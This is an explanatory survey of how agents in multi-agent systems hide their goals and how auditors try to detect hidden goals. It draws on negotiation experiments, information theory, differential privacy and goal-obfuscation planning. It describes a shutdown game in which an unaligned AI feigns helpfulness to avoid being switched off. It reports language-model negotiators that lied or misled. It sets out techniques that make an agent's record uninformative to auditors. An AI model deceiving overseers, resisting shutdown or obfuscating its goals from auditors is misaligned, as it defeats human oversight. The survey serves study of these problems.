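# Hiding one's own goals and detecting others' hidden goals in multi-agent systems

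## Private goals and the three kinds of observer

In a multi-agent system, two or more autonomous agents act and affect one another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines such a system for AI as a network of agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and pursue either their own objectives or those of a principal, the person or organisation they act for. An agent in such a system often gains by hiding its own goal and by working out the goals of others. Research covers both activities and the problem they create together, which is how to check on an agent that has a legitimate reason to hide its goal.

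Suppose a company sends a software agent to buy a machine part on an online market. The company hopes to pay 500 dollars but would pay up to 1,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to explain why the buyer's agent needs to know the ceiling and the seller's agent must not learn it. The buyer's agent uses the ceiling to decide when to accept, counter or walk away. A seller who knew it would know how far to push before losing the sale. An auditor who polices the market wants to know whether the buyer's agent has agreed with other buyers' agents to hold prices down.

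Both halves of the example have precedents. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude agents bargain on behalf of about seventy people for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Erdogan and colleagues. Human firms have long fixed prices. Four battery recyclers colluded from 2009 to 2012 to lower what they paid scrap dealers for used car batteries, and three of them received fines totalling €68 million, according to the European Union's *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (2022). Fines in a later case, over the chemical ethylene, came to €260 million.

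An agent's goal, or intention, is what it is trying to bring about. Models represent a goal as a target state, such as owning the part by Friday, or as a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer's reward is its price ceiling minus the price if there is a deal and zero otherwise. The buyer is instructed to infer the other side's hidden type from prices and language, and never to reveal its own ceiling.

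An agent's record is everything a given observer sees of it, which can include its actions, states, messages and logs. The seller's record of the purchasing agent contains the offers the agent sent to that seller. The market operator may have every bid the agent made, and the company can read the agent's internal logs.

A rival is an observer who would use knowledge of the agent's goal against it. Here the rival is the seller, who wants to know the agent's price ceiling. A partner would use the same knowledge to coordinate with the agent. The company's delivery agent, for example, needs to know which part is coming and when. An auditor, human or machine, checks whether the agent is pursuing a forbidden goal. The auditor may be a competition authority, the market operator or the agent's own principal. In theory, it could need only a yes-or-no answer and not the ceiling itself.

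One observer can hold several of these roles. Another buyer's agent competes for the same part, but if the two make a pact, each becomes the other's partner and the auditor tries to catch them both. A seller is also partly a partner, since both sides want to find a deal that suits them. Erdogan and colleagues found that revealing the other side's values had mixed effects. When two agents swapped goods, telling each the other's exact values instead of only a ranking raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum. In auctions, the same change cut the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and worthwhile trades fell through.

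A seller who learns the buyer's ceiling may gain less than bargaining theory predicts. In theory, a side that alone knows both limits can take most of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five language models haggle over groceries. Buyers took an average of 40 to 53 per cent of the surplus, depending on the model, when neither side knew the other's limit, and 58 to 70 per cent when only the seller did. The informed sellers made concessions towards the buyer's opening position.

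That changed with training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to maximise the seller's profit, and it raised prices by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the harsher method, the average price exceeded the buyer's ceiling. Training changed how the seller bargained overall, so the ceiling cannot explain the whole increase. Still, it would be rash to assume that sellers will stay bad at this.

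The conflict between hiding and checking takes two forms, and it helps to keep them apart. One arises within a single agent's record, which rival and auditor both read. Suppose the purchasing agent offers 600 dollars and refuses to move. A low ceiling would explain that, and so would a pact with other buyers. The auditor could tell the two apart much more easily if it knew the ceiling, which is exactly the number the agent is hiding from the seller. (There are hard limits on what any observer can infer from a record, and the next section derives them.)

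The other form comes from the rules of the market. The company would like a rule that keeps its agent's instructions and messages confidential. But the same rule would protect the sellers' agents, so the company could not check whether the sellers had fixed prices against it, even if its own agent had nothing to hide.

### Silence, obfuscation and deception

The purchasing agent can stay silent about its ceiling. Obfuscation takes more work because the agent must choose actions or messages that make its record fit several possible goals. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a study that trains a seller model, for example, every simulated buyer opens at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price whatever its budget, so the seller cannot tell from the opening bids which buyers are rich. Nothing in those bids is false. Active deception begins when the agent falsely writes that it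 cannot go above 600 dollars.

Among the formal definitions, the one in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) suits this example best. To deceive, on that account, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief which the deceiver does not share. Spelled out, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
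3. S does not believe φ.

Let φ be "this buyer cannot pay more than 600 dollars" and let T's decision be to sell at 600. The behavioural test for "intentionally" is whether the agent would have been willing to act differently if the sale at 600 had been certain anyway. Silence does not count as deception under the informal statement, since a seller who guesses the ceiling wrongly has formed the false belief without the buyer's help. Obfuscation mostly does not count either, although the boundary is not sharp. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) points out that deception need not depart from the truth, and a buyer who makes a great show of reluctance over a 550-dollar offer may create the same false belief as one who lies.

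Other definitions are broader. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, and does not require intent. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive by its effect on behaviour, without reference to beliefs. Its running example is a shutdown game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and only the AI can see which. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The AI gets 1 point for helping if aligned or refusing if unaligned, and loses 1 otherwise. It also gets 10 for staying on and loses 10 for being shut down. The human gets 1 point for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 otherwise.

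If the AI always acted according to its type, the human would shut down any AI that refused to help. An unaligned AI therefore does better by helping, which earns it 9 points instead of minus 9. But if both types help, the human cannot infer the AI's type from its behavior, and no response is better than leaving the AI on. Ward and colleagues find an incentive to deceive here because the AI's behavior influences the human only when the human cannot see the AI's type, and because a human who could see the type would act differently.

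A buying agent that merely keeps its maximum price private can count as deceptive by that standard, because the seller would have asked for more if it had known the maximum. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth. Their definition covers lies of omission, and they argue that a high standard of truthfulness may be desirable in safety-critical uses. In a market, however, it would classify every competent haggler as deceptive. The narrower definition is more useful for distinguishing agents with private goals from agents that mislead.

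Language models left to themselves do not reliably stop at withholding information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model grade the honesty of agents that knew both limits, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, 2 withholding without lying, and 3 and 4 increasing openness. When the other side lacked that knowledge, the average grades ran from 1.01 to 1.26. The exact averages deserve little weight because a single model did the grading, but the agents had clearly done more than withhold information.

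Keeping a goal private is not evidence that the goal is bad. The honest purchasing agent hides its maximum price for the same reason as the price-fixer, and the law expects it to. Telling the wrong party is what raises suspicion. Buyers who exchange their maximum prices with each other, without any genuine joint negotiation, look like a cartel under the European Union's guidelines, according to *Getting Ready For a Group Discount* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A lawful buying group must tell suppliers that it is negotiating jointly but need not disclose who its members are, according to another law firm, Van Bael & Bellis (2023).

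### Measuring what an observer learns

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which an agent's hiding its goals should change an auditor's suspicion. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, multiplied by the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall chance of the evidence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 purchasing agents fix prices, and that all 20 hide their maximum price, as do 931 of the 980 honest agents. An auditor who sees an agent hide its maximum price should raise the probability of guilt from 2 per cent to 20/951, or 2.1 per cent. If 15 of the guilty agents and 5 of the honest ones send their maximum price to a competing buyer, an auditor who sees an agent do this should raise the probability to 15/20, or 75 per cent.

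Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing anything. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, each buyer has a low, medium or high budget with equal probability, so a seller starts with log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about a buyer's budget.

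Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The opening offers in that study come from the same range for every budget, so their mutual information with the budget level is zero. If each buyer had opened at half its budget, the offer would have identified the level, because the three budget ranges do not overlap, and the mutual information would have been the full 1.58 bits. If the offer had shown only whether the budget was high, the seller would have had no uncertainty left a third of the time and one bit left otherwise, an average of 0.67 bits. The mutual information would then have been 0.92 bits. Auditors can also use mutual information to detect collusion, as in a framework by Bonjour and colleagues mentioned in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025).

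An auditor's test has a detection rate, which is the share of guilty agents it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent agents it flags. If the auditor of those 1,000 agents uses a test with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it flags 18 of the 20 price-fixers and 49 of the 980 honest agents, so only 27 per cent of the flagged agents are guilty. A low false-alarm rate is therefore important when guilt is rare. If the two rates are equal, a flag carries no information about guilt. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that the rates are equal for tests that use only one bidder's prices when the bidders coordinate in a particular way.

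### Where the study came from

The subject draws on several lines of research that developed mostly separately. Researchers in plan recognition studied how an observer can infer from an agent's actions what it is trying to do. Researchers in privacy-preserving planning wanted agents to plan together without revealing their private data. In robotics, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had the opposite aim in 2013. They studied legible motion, which lets a person quickly tell what the robot is heading for.

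*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) combines these strands in one framework. It has an agent with a goal, an observer with a list of candidate goals, and an observation model that determines what the observer sees of each action. A candidate goal remains possible if some plan for it fits everything seen so far. Legibility means minimizing the number of goals that remain possible, and goal obfuscation, which in this literature is the same as privacy, means maximizing it. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k goals remain possible.

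The number of goals that remain possible also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. An observer who expects the shortest route can rule out more goals than one who allows any route that reaches the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish "hiding the truth", where several goals stay possible, from "showing the false", where a decoy looks more likely than the real goal. They use "security" for a stricter requirement than privacy. The planning method must produce the same observations whichever candidate goal is real, so that an adversary who reruns it with each candidate learns nothing.

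The framework has a single observer, which is cooperative in one half of the classification and adversarial in the other. In the surveyed work, this observer is passive, meaning that it watches and draws conclusions but does not move to get a better view or intervene. The framework does not yet include an auditor who reads the same record that a rival reads.

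## Why hiding from a rival also hides from an auditor

A seller and an auditor who read the same record of the purchasing agent start with the same evidence about its goals. If the agent makes its offers less informative to hide those goals from the seller, the auditor also learns less. Information theory gives a measure of this loss.

Write G for the goal and O for the record. Their mutual information is I(G;O) = H(G) − H(G|O), where H(G|O) is the average entropy of the goal that remains once an observer has read the record. Both observers then compute something from the record, perhaps a guess at the agent's price ceiling or a score for how suspicious it looks. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation t can add information about the goal:

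I(G; t(O)) ≤ I(G; O)

Whoever holds the record could run the computation, so the result cannot contain anything about the goal that the record lacked. A cleverer analyst gets closer to the limit but cannot pass it. If the mutual information is zero, no observer can guess the goal from the record better than chance, as Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, point out. (They also use the quantity to train agents, which the next section describes.)

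### How often an observer must guess wrong

Suppose the purchasing agent has one of eight equally likely goals. Seven are lawful goals of buying the part for at most a set price, which ranges from 700 to 1,000 dollars in steps of 50. The eighth is to hold the price at 600 dollars under a pact with other buyers. An observer starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the record leaks half a bit, leaving 2.5 bits on average.

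Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts those remaining bits into a minimum error rate. Imagine that the observer has made a guess and that someone then reveals the true goal in two steps. Saying whether the guess was right takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, which happens with probability p, naming the true goal takes at most log₂ N more bits, where N is the number of goals. Together the two steps must remove all the remaining uncertainty, so H(G|O) ≤ 1 + p log₂ N. Rearranged, this gives

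p ≥ (H(G|O) − 1) / log₂ N

In the example, p is at least (2.5 − 1)/3, or 50 per cent, so both the seller and the auditor will name the wrong goal at least half the time, whatever method they use.

This version of the inequality is slightly loose. Recording whether a guess is right usually takes less than a full bit, and a wrong guess already rules out one goal. Allowing for both raises the minimum error to about 54 per cent. An observer with no record would be wrong 87.5 per cent of the time, so a leak of half a bit out of three can raise the success rate from 12.5 to 46 per cent. A record reaches that limit if it names the true goal 46 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random.

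Mutual information is also only an average, so a low value doesn't mean the goal stays hidden in every deal. An agent that fully reveals its goal in one deal out of six, and reveals nothing in the other five, leaks the same half bit per deal.

### What a privacy guarantee does to a test for guilt

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not rely on averaging over goals. Computer scientists developed it for databases, where changing one person's entry should barely change the probability of any published answer. The definition works just as well with an agent's goal in place of the entry. A record satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two goals g and g′ and any set S of possible records,

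P(O ∈ S | g) ≤ e^ε × P(O ∈ S | g′) + δ

ε limits how much more likely a record can be under one goal than under another, and δ allows a small chance that this protection fails. The agent that reveals its goal in one deal out of six meets the definition only if δ is at least 1/6.

Now let S be the set of records that an auditor's test flags, g the forbidden goal and g′ a lawful one. The left-hand side is then the test's detection rate, and the probability on the right is its false-alarm rate:

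detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proves this for δ = 0, even when the tester knows exactly how the privacy mechanism works and how the underlying data are distributed.

If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, an auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect at most 1.65 per cent of the guilty, because e^0.5 is about 1.65. Among the 1,000 purchasing agents of the previous section, 20 of them price-fixers, such a test would flag about ten innocent agents and, on average, at most 0.33 guilty ones. As ε falls towards zero, the highest possible detection rate falls towards the false-alarm rate, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes.

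The seller faces the same limit. Suppose it wants to identify the buyers who would pay 1,000 dollars while mistaking at most 1 per cent of the 700-dollar buyers for them. It will identify at most 1.65 per cent of the 1,000-dollar buyers, which is the protection the company wanted for its agent. But a market operator who imposed the guarantee on every agent's record would protect the price-fixers equally well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count incompatible security requirements like these among the basic difficulties of securing multi-agent systems.

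### Ten observations instead of one

The guarantee weakens as observations accumulate. If each of ten observations satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5, and the agent draws independent noise for each, the ten together satisfy it with ε = 5. The bound above on the detection rate is then e^5 × 1 per cent, or about 148 per cent, so it no longer limits detection.

A second form of the bound still works here. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that the definition is equivalent to a pair of inequalities. One is the bound above. The other comes from exchanging the two goals and looking at the agents that the test does not flag:

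detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-alarm rate)

For a single observation this bound is 40 per cent, so the tighter limit of 1.65 per cent applies. For ten observations the bound is 99.3 per cent, which does not rule out an auditor catching nearly everyone.

Simply adding up the ε's overstates how much the auditor can detect, except at extreme error rates. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact limit, which for ten observations is a detection rate of about 22 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms. The least private records that the definition permits reach this limit. Each observation yields one of two marks, and a guilty agent produces the incriminating one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for an innocent agent. The best test flags agents with at least eight incriminating marks out of ten, along with a few of those with seven. About fifty observations would bring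 the detection rate to 90 per cent.

A seller who gets the same ten observations gains just as much, for any pair of price ceilings that the record separates equally well. The exact limit also applies to an observer who bases each question on earlier answers, as a haggling seller does. Erdmann (2017), in *Topology of Privacy*, recalls a similar finding about databases, that repeated statistical queries about n people will expose even a single attribute of an individual unless the answers contain noise on the order of at least √n.

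All this depends on the agent drawing new noise each time. If it draws noise once and presents the same noisy record ten times, the last nine copies add no information, so both the seller and the auditor take longer to discover what the agent is hiding.

### When the auditor needs only one fact

An auditor may only need to know whether the agent has the forbidden goal. Let F be this yes-or-no fact. If one goal in eight is forbidden, the entropy of F is −(1/8) log₂ (1/8) − (7/8) log₂ (7/8), or about 0.54 bits, compared with 3 bits for the agent's exact goal.

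The goal determines F, so by the data-processing inequality, a record that carries no information about the goal also carries none about F. Complete secrecy about the goal therefore prevents even an auditor who only wants to know F from learning it. But an agent can reveal F and keep most of its goal private. If a seller learns only that an agent's goal is lawful, the seven price ceilings remain equally likely, and the seller's chance of guessing the goal correctly rises only from 1 in 8 to 1 in 7.

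When a record reveals only part of the agent's goal, the number of bits it reveals does not determine who benefits. The following table shows five possible records for the eight-goal agent. The third column gives the success rate of the rival's best guess, averaged over all agents, guilty and innocent.

| What the record shows | Bits about the goal | Rival names the goal | Auditor's detection rate | False-alarm rate |
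|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12.5% | Same as false alarms | Any |
| The true goal 46% of the time, otherwise another at random | 0.5 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| A flag on 96% of agents with the forbidden goal and on nobody else | 0.5 | 24.5% | 96% | 0% |
| The exact answer to the auditor's question | 0.54 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| The true goal if it is lawful, otherwise a random lawful goal | 2.46 | 87.5% | Same as false alarms | Any |

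The two records each leak half a bit, but they help the seller and the auditor in different ways. One gives the seller a good idea of the agent's price ceiling and the auditor a mediocre test. The other gives the auditor an excellent test, and nearly all of the seller's extra success comes from recognising the guilty agents. Fano's bound of 50 per cent holds for both records because it applies to the error in naming one of eight goals, not the error in answering yes or no.

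In the last row, price-fixers imitate honest buyers. The record leaks 2.46 of the 3 bits and the seller almost always knows the ceiling, but the auditor learns nothing. Mutual information limits how much an auditor can learn but does not guarantee that it learns anything. Even if honest agents made their goals fully transparent, the auditor would be no better off as long as the guilty ones copied them.

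The half-bit flag also relies on someone who knows the goal to set it truthfully, and a guilty agent has an incentive not to. A later section covers cryptographic proofs of a single fact, which address this problem.

### Five assumptions

The argument that secrecy from a rival is also secrecy from an auditor assumes that the two observers have

1. the same sensors,
2. the same background knowledge,
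3. the same moment of observation,
4. the same question, and
5. the same computing power.

If one of these fails, an agent may be able to hide its goal from one observer but not the other. With the yes-or-no auditor, for example, the question differs.

A difference in sensors is the most familiar. Suppose the auditor reads the agent's internal logs, L, as well as the offers that the seller sees. Then the auditor's information is

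I(G; O, L) = I(G; O) + I(G; L | O)

and the last term is its advantage over the seller. If the logs state the goal outright, the advantage in the eight-goal example is the full 2.5 bits that the offers left hidden. Sensors can also differ in less obvious ways. Strouse and colleagues distinguish an observer who sees an agent's states and actions from one who sees only its states. The second kind of observer may watch a robot's arm move without seeing the torques that the robot applies to its joints.

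The auditor and the rival do not need separate sources, because a designer can give the auditor a record and the rival a copy with noise added. This follows from a 1953 theorem, restated by Kairouz and colleagues, about records used to choose between two hypotheses. If one record allows tests at least as good as another's at every false-alarm rate, whoever holds the better record can reproduce the worse one by adding randomness. Adding noise to a measurement that both parties share does not give the auditor this advantage, a problem discussed further in the section on detecting attacks.

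Background knowledge can make a harmless-looking record revealing. Erdmann recounts how someone linked anonymous health insurance summaries to voter registration data by postcode, sex and date of birth to obtain the health record of the governor of Massachusetts. In a data set that Netflix released without names, eight ratings with their dates were generally enough to single out 99 per cent of viewers, even with some errors. A seller who has bought the company's past bidding data could similarly find information in records that look like noise to an auditor without that data.

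An agent can also create the difference on purpose. Suppose the eight goals are numbered from 0 to 7. The agent picks a random secret number from the same range, adds it to its goal's number, and publishes the remainder after division by 8. Every goal remains equally likely to a seller, who learns zero bits about the goal from the published number. An auditor who knows the secret number can subtract it modulo 8 and learn all three bits, which identify the goal. The agent must use a new secret number each time, or the seller could compare published numbers and learn how the goals behind them differ.

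Differential privacy withstands background knowledge better than most kinds of secrecy. Kairouz and colleagues emphasise that its guarantee holds whatever else an adversary knows about the data, though it limits only what the record adds to that knowledge. The guarantee does not hold against someone who knows the random numbers that produced the noise. An auditor with access to those numbers could subtract the noise and test the original record, while the seller's limit of 1.65 per cent would still apply.

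An auditor can sometimes wait for more evidence when a seller needs an answer before the deal closes. In the example with ε = 0.5, a seller who meets the agent once faces the limit of 1.65 per cent, while an auditor who reviews ten deals afterwards faces 22 per cent. By then, however, the cartel has already had its low prices. The order in which facts come out also matters. Erdmann uses a toy health study of four patients, in which only patient 1 smokes and only patients 1 and 2 have cancer. If patient 1 first reveals that he smokes, anyone with the table can identify him and infer the cancer. If he first reveals the cancer, two candidates remain until he mentions smoking. The observer ends up knowing the same facts either way, but an agent whose rival must act early gains from the second order.

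### Limits on any observer and limits on a bounded one

Fano's inequality and the differential-privacy bounds hold even against a rival or auditor with unlimited computing power and perfect software. The secret-number scheme is just as strong as long as the number stays secret, because no computation would help the seller.

Ordinary encryption protects a goal differently, by making it hard to compute from the message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, these have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with infinite computing power could decrypt them. With RSA and a known public key, the encrypted text contains exactly as much information as the plain text, but an observer who cannot break the encryption can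 extract almost none of it.

Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Let H_V(G) be the lowest average surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability given to the true goal, that any method in V achieves without the record. Let H_V(G|O) be the lowest it achieves with the record. The usable information is the difference:

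I_V(O → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G|O)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because decrypting a message raises the usable information from almost none to a great deal. The inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), discussing the same measure, explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes a related approach but limits the observer's running time, and separates the structure such an observer can find from what still looks random to it.

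Encryption can thus hide a goal from a rival but not from an auditor who sees the same messages, if the auditor has the key or a much more powerful computer. The rival may instead have the advantage, since a large trading firm could have more computing power than the authority that supervises it. Protection that depends on limited computing power can also expire. A seller who stores today's encrypted messages may be able to read them in ten years, when a buyer's price ceiling will be worthless but its long-term strategy may not be.

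Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon's mutual information, which, as Xu and colleagues explain, is notoriously hard to estimate when records are long and complicated. A designer can train models of a given kind to predict the goal from sample records, then check them on fresh ones. If the models are not too complex, the designer can prove that the estimate is close to the true value for that kind of model. Similarly, in differential privacy, testers can attack a system and use their success to calculate a lower bound on ε. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this as privacy auditing.

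Either method can prove that a record leaks, but not that it is free of leaks, because a rival may use a better model or an attack that nobody tried. An auditor whose model finds nothing suspicious in a record should be equally cautious about concluding that there is nothing to find.

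## Showing or hiding a goal through behaviour

An agent can encrypt its messages, but it usually has to act where others can see it. A delivery robot must cross the floor, and a purchasing agent must place orders. An observer can infer an agent's goal from these actions because different goals require different actions. However, most goals can be reached in more than one way, and some ways reveal the goal much earlier than others.

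### Training an agent to signal or to hide

Strouse and colleagues trained agents either to signal their goals or to hide them, setting a single number to choose between the two. In their setting, each episode starts with a randomly chosen goal that only the agent knows. A second agent, the observer, has to infer the goal from the first agent's behaviour. The first agent knows whether the observer is a friend or a rival, but it trains alone, with no model of the observer. Earlier methods, including the legible robot motion of Dragan and colleagues, optimised behaviour using an explicit model of the observer.

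The agent learns to maximise

J = E[r] + βI

where E[r] is its expected reward for reaching the goal and I is the mutual information between the goal and something the watcher can see. If β is positive, the agent gains by giving information away, so it signals. If β is negative, information costs it something, so it hides. The size of β determines how much reward the agent will give up to do either.

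One choice for I is the action information, I(A;G|S), which is what an action A reveals about the goal G to a watcher who also sees the agent's state S. Let π_g(a|s) be the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes action a in state s when its goal is g. Averaging the policies over all goals, weighted by how likely each goal is, gives a base policy π₀(a|s). This is what a watcher who knew nothing about the goal would expect the agent to do. In each state, the method measures the gap between the two policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

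KL = Σₐ π_g(a|s) log₂ [π_g(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The action information is the average of this divergence over goals and states.

Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, one on the left and one on the right. If it always steps towards its goal, the base policy is half left and half right, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and a single step reveals the goal. If it steps towards its goal only 75 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise, the divergence falls to 0.19 bits. If it steps upwards whichever goal it has, the divergence is zero.

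The sum of the divergences over an episode is, on average, at least as large as the mutual information between the goal and everything the agent did. An agent that reduces this sum towards zero therefore hides its goal from anyone who sees its states and actions.

Training uses a modified reward, r̃ = r + β × KL, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal at random and let the agent act until the episode ends.
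2. At every step, compute the divergence between the policy for that goal and the base policy, multiply it by β, and add it to the reward.
3. For every step, add up the modified rewards from there to the end, with later ones counting for less, and subtract the total that the agent expected from that state.
4. Make an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Also adjust the policy directly, to raise the divergence in the current state if β is positive and lower it if β is negative.
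5. Update the expected totals.

The direct adjustment in step 4 changes what the agent reveals about its goal at its current position. The rest of step 4 steers the agent towards positions where it can later collect reward and signal or hide its goal, such as a corridor that leads to both goals.

The alternative choice for I is the state information, I(S;G), for watchers who see where the agent is but not what it does. The algorithm counts how often the agent visits each state under each goal, and replaces the modified reward with

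r̃ = r + β (1 − p(g|s) + log [p(s|g) / p(s)])

A hiding agent is now penalised for being in states that it rarely visits when it has other goals. Each episode also updates the policies for those other goals, so a signalling agent learns to avoid the current state when it has a different goal, while a hiding agent learns to pass through it. The method relies on counting visits to each state, which becomes impractical when there are many states.

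The experiments date from 2018 and are very small. One used a 5-by-5 grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the correct corner and lost 1 point for reaching the wrong one. With β = 0.025, it signalled its goal by moving sideways at once. With β = −0.025, it hid its goal by moving up until it had to turn. For example, an agent starting in the middle of the bottom row can reach either corner in six moves. It reveals its goal on the first move if it is signalling and on the fifth if it is hiding, and it arrives at the same time either way.

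Strouse and colleagues then froze each trained agent, trained ten watchers against it, and kept the best one. The watcher took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when the agent hid its goal than when it signalled it. With an agent trained at β = 0, the time fell in between, closer to the result for the signalling agent. Most of the gap therefore came from hiding, and the goal of an agent trained without regard to the watcher was already fairly easy to infer.

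On the grid, the agent could hide its goal without travelling further, because it could choose between equally short routes. In a second game, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open one of two doors. It could take the key for the correct door, which revealed the goal, or a master key that opened both doors but lay on a longer route. Each extra step reduced the reward by a fifth, since training used a discount factor of 0.8. With β = −0.25, the agent still learned to go for the master key on about half of starts. The watcher, which started closer to the doors, won or tied almost every race against agents that signalled their goal or ignored the watcher, but much less than half the races against the hiding agent.

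Later researchers have used larger and more realistic settings, though often with a different objective. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) make an agent's path as unpredictable as possible while keeping its expected reward above a set level. They use a 10-by-10 grid and an agent whose own sensors are noisy, and they prove that better sensors never reduce the unpredictability an agent can achieve. But an unpredictable path can still reveal a goal. Suppose an agent picks at random among a hundred routes to the left corner or a hundred to the right, depending on its goal. Its individual steps are hard to predict, but its goal becomes obvious once the two sets of routes separate.

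Physics also limits how long a heavy robot can hide its aim. *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (2026) studies when a robot becomes committed to a shot, and estimates what it can still do at a given moment by running many trial continuations from that point. Once the robot's momentum leaves only one corner of the goal within reach, its movement reveals where it is aiming, whatever its policy.

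### Plans that still fit several goals at the end

The agent hiding its goal on the grid only delays the observer's discovery of it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, compute plans that keep the observer from identifying the goal even after the last action. This is possible because their observer sees less than the one on the grid. It knows the starting state, the possible actions and the candidate goals, but it cannot always tell which action the agent took, because several actions can produce the same observation.

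The observer keeps a set of states that the world might be in:

1. It starts with every state that fits the first observation.
2. When a new observation arrives, it takes each state in the set and tries every action possible there. It keeps the resulting state if that action would have produced the observation.
3. After the last observation, a candidate goal is still possible if it holds in at least one of the remaining states.

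Both k-ambiguous and j-legible plans must achieve the true goal. A k-ambiguous plan must also keep at least k − 1 decoy goals possible to the end, while a j-legible plan must leave at most j goals possible.

One of their examples is a puzzle with four blocks. B stands on C, C on A, and A on D, which is on the table. The sensors show whether the gripper lifts a block from the table or from another block, and which of these two kinds of surface it puts the block down on, but not which block it is. The true goal is to have A on B, and the decoys are B on C and D on C.

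The shortest plan takes six actions. The robot moves B and then C to the table, then lifts A off D and stacks it on B. At each stage, only one block has another beneath it and none on top, so the observer can work out which block the robot lifted. It concludes that A is now on B, C or D. This rules out both decoys, so the shortest plan reveals the goal despite the crude sensors.

The 3-ambiguous plan that Kulkarni and colleagues report takes twelve actions. After stacking A on B, the robot picks up C and puts it back, does the same with D, and finally stacks C on D. The observer would have seen the same sequence if B or D had ended up on C, so all three goals remain possible. Eight actions would have been enough, because the robot could have stacked C on D immediately, but the planner's greedy search does not guarantee the shortest plan.

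That search tracks both the real state and the observer's set of states. Each option's score is the estimated distance from the real state to the true goal plus the estimated distance from the observer's set to the decoys. The search stops when the true goal holds in the real state and each decoy holds in at least one state in the observer's set. If it finds no such plan, it tries another combination of decoys. To find a legible plan, the search subtracts the distance from the observer's set to the goals that the plan should rule out, so it favours moves that increase that distance. In the worst case, deciding whether a suitable plan exists takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

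Kulkarni and colleagues tested both kinds of plan on 35 standard planning problems, with k = 5 and j = 3. In the blocks problems, ambiguous plans averaged 9.3 observations and legible ones 6.9, because hiding the goal involved time-wasting actions. But legible plans were often harder to find. In the blocks problems, the planner took an average of 204 seconds to find a legible plan and 32 seconds to find an ambiguous one, and it found no legible plan for 3 of the 15 problems. An agent may be unable to show its goal even to a partner when the sensors are poor.

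A real robot also carried out both kinds of plan. Its goal was to add sugar to a cup, and the alternative was salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracted the human observer by asking them to stir, then used an unlabelled container. To show the ingredient, it asked the observer to pass the container labelled as sugar.

A count of the possible goals doesn't measure how likely each one is. If five goals remain possible, the observer has at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of uncertainty, and much less if one goal explains the record far better than the others.

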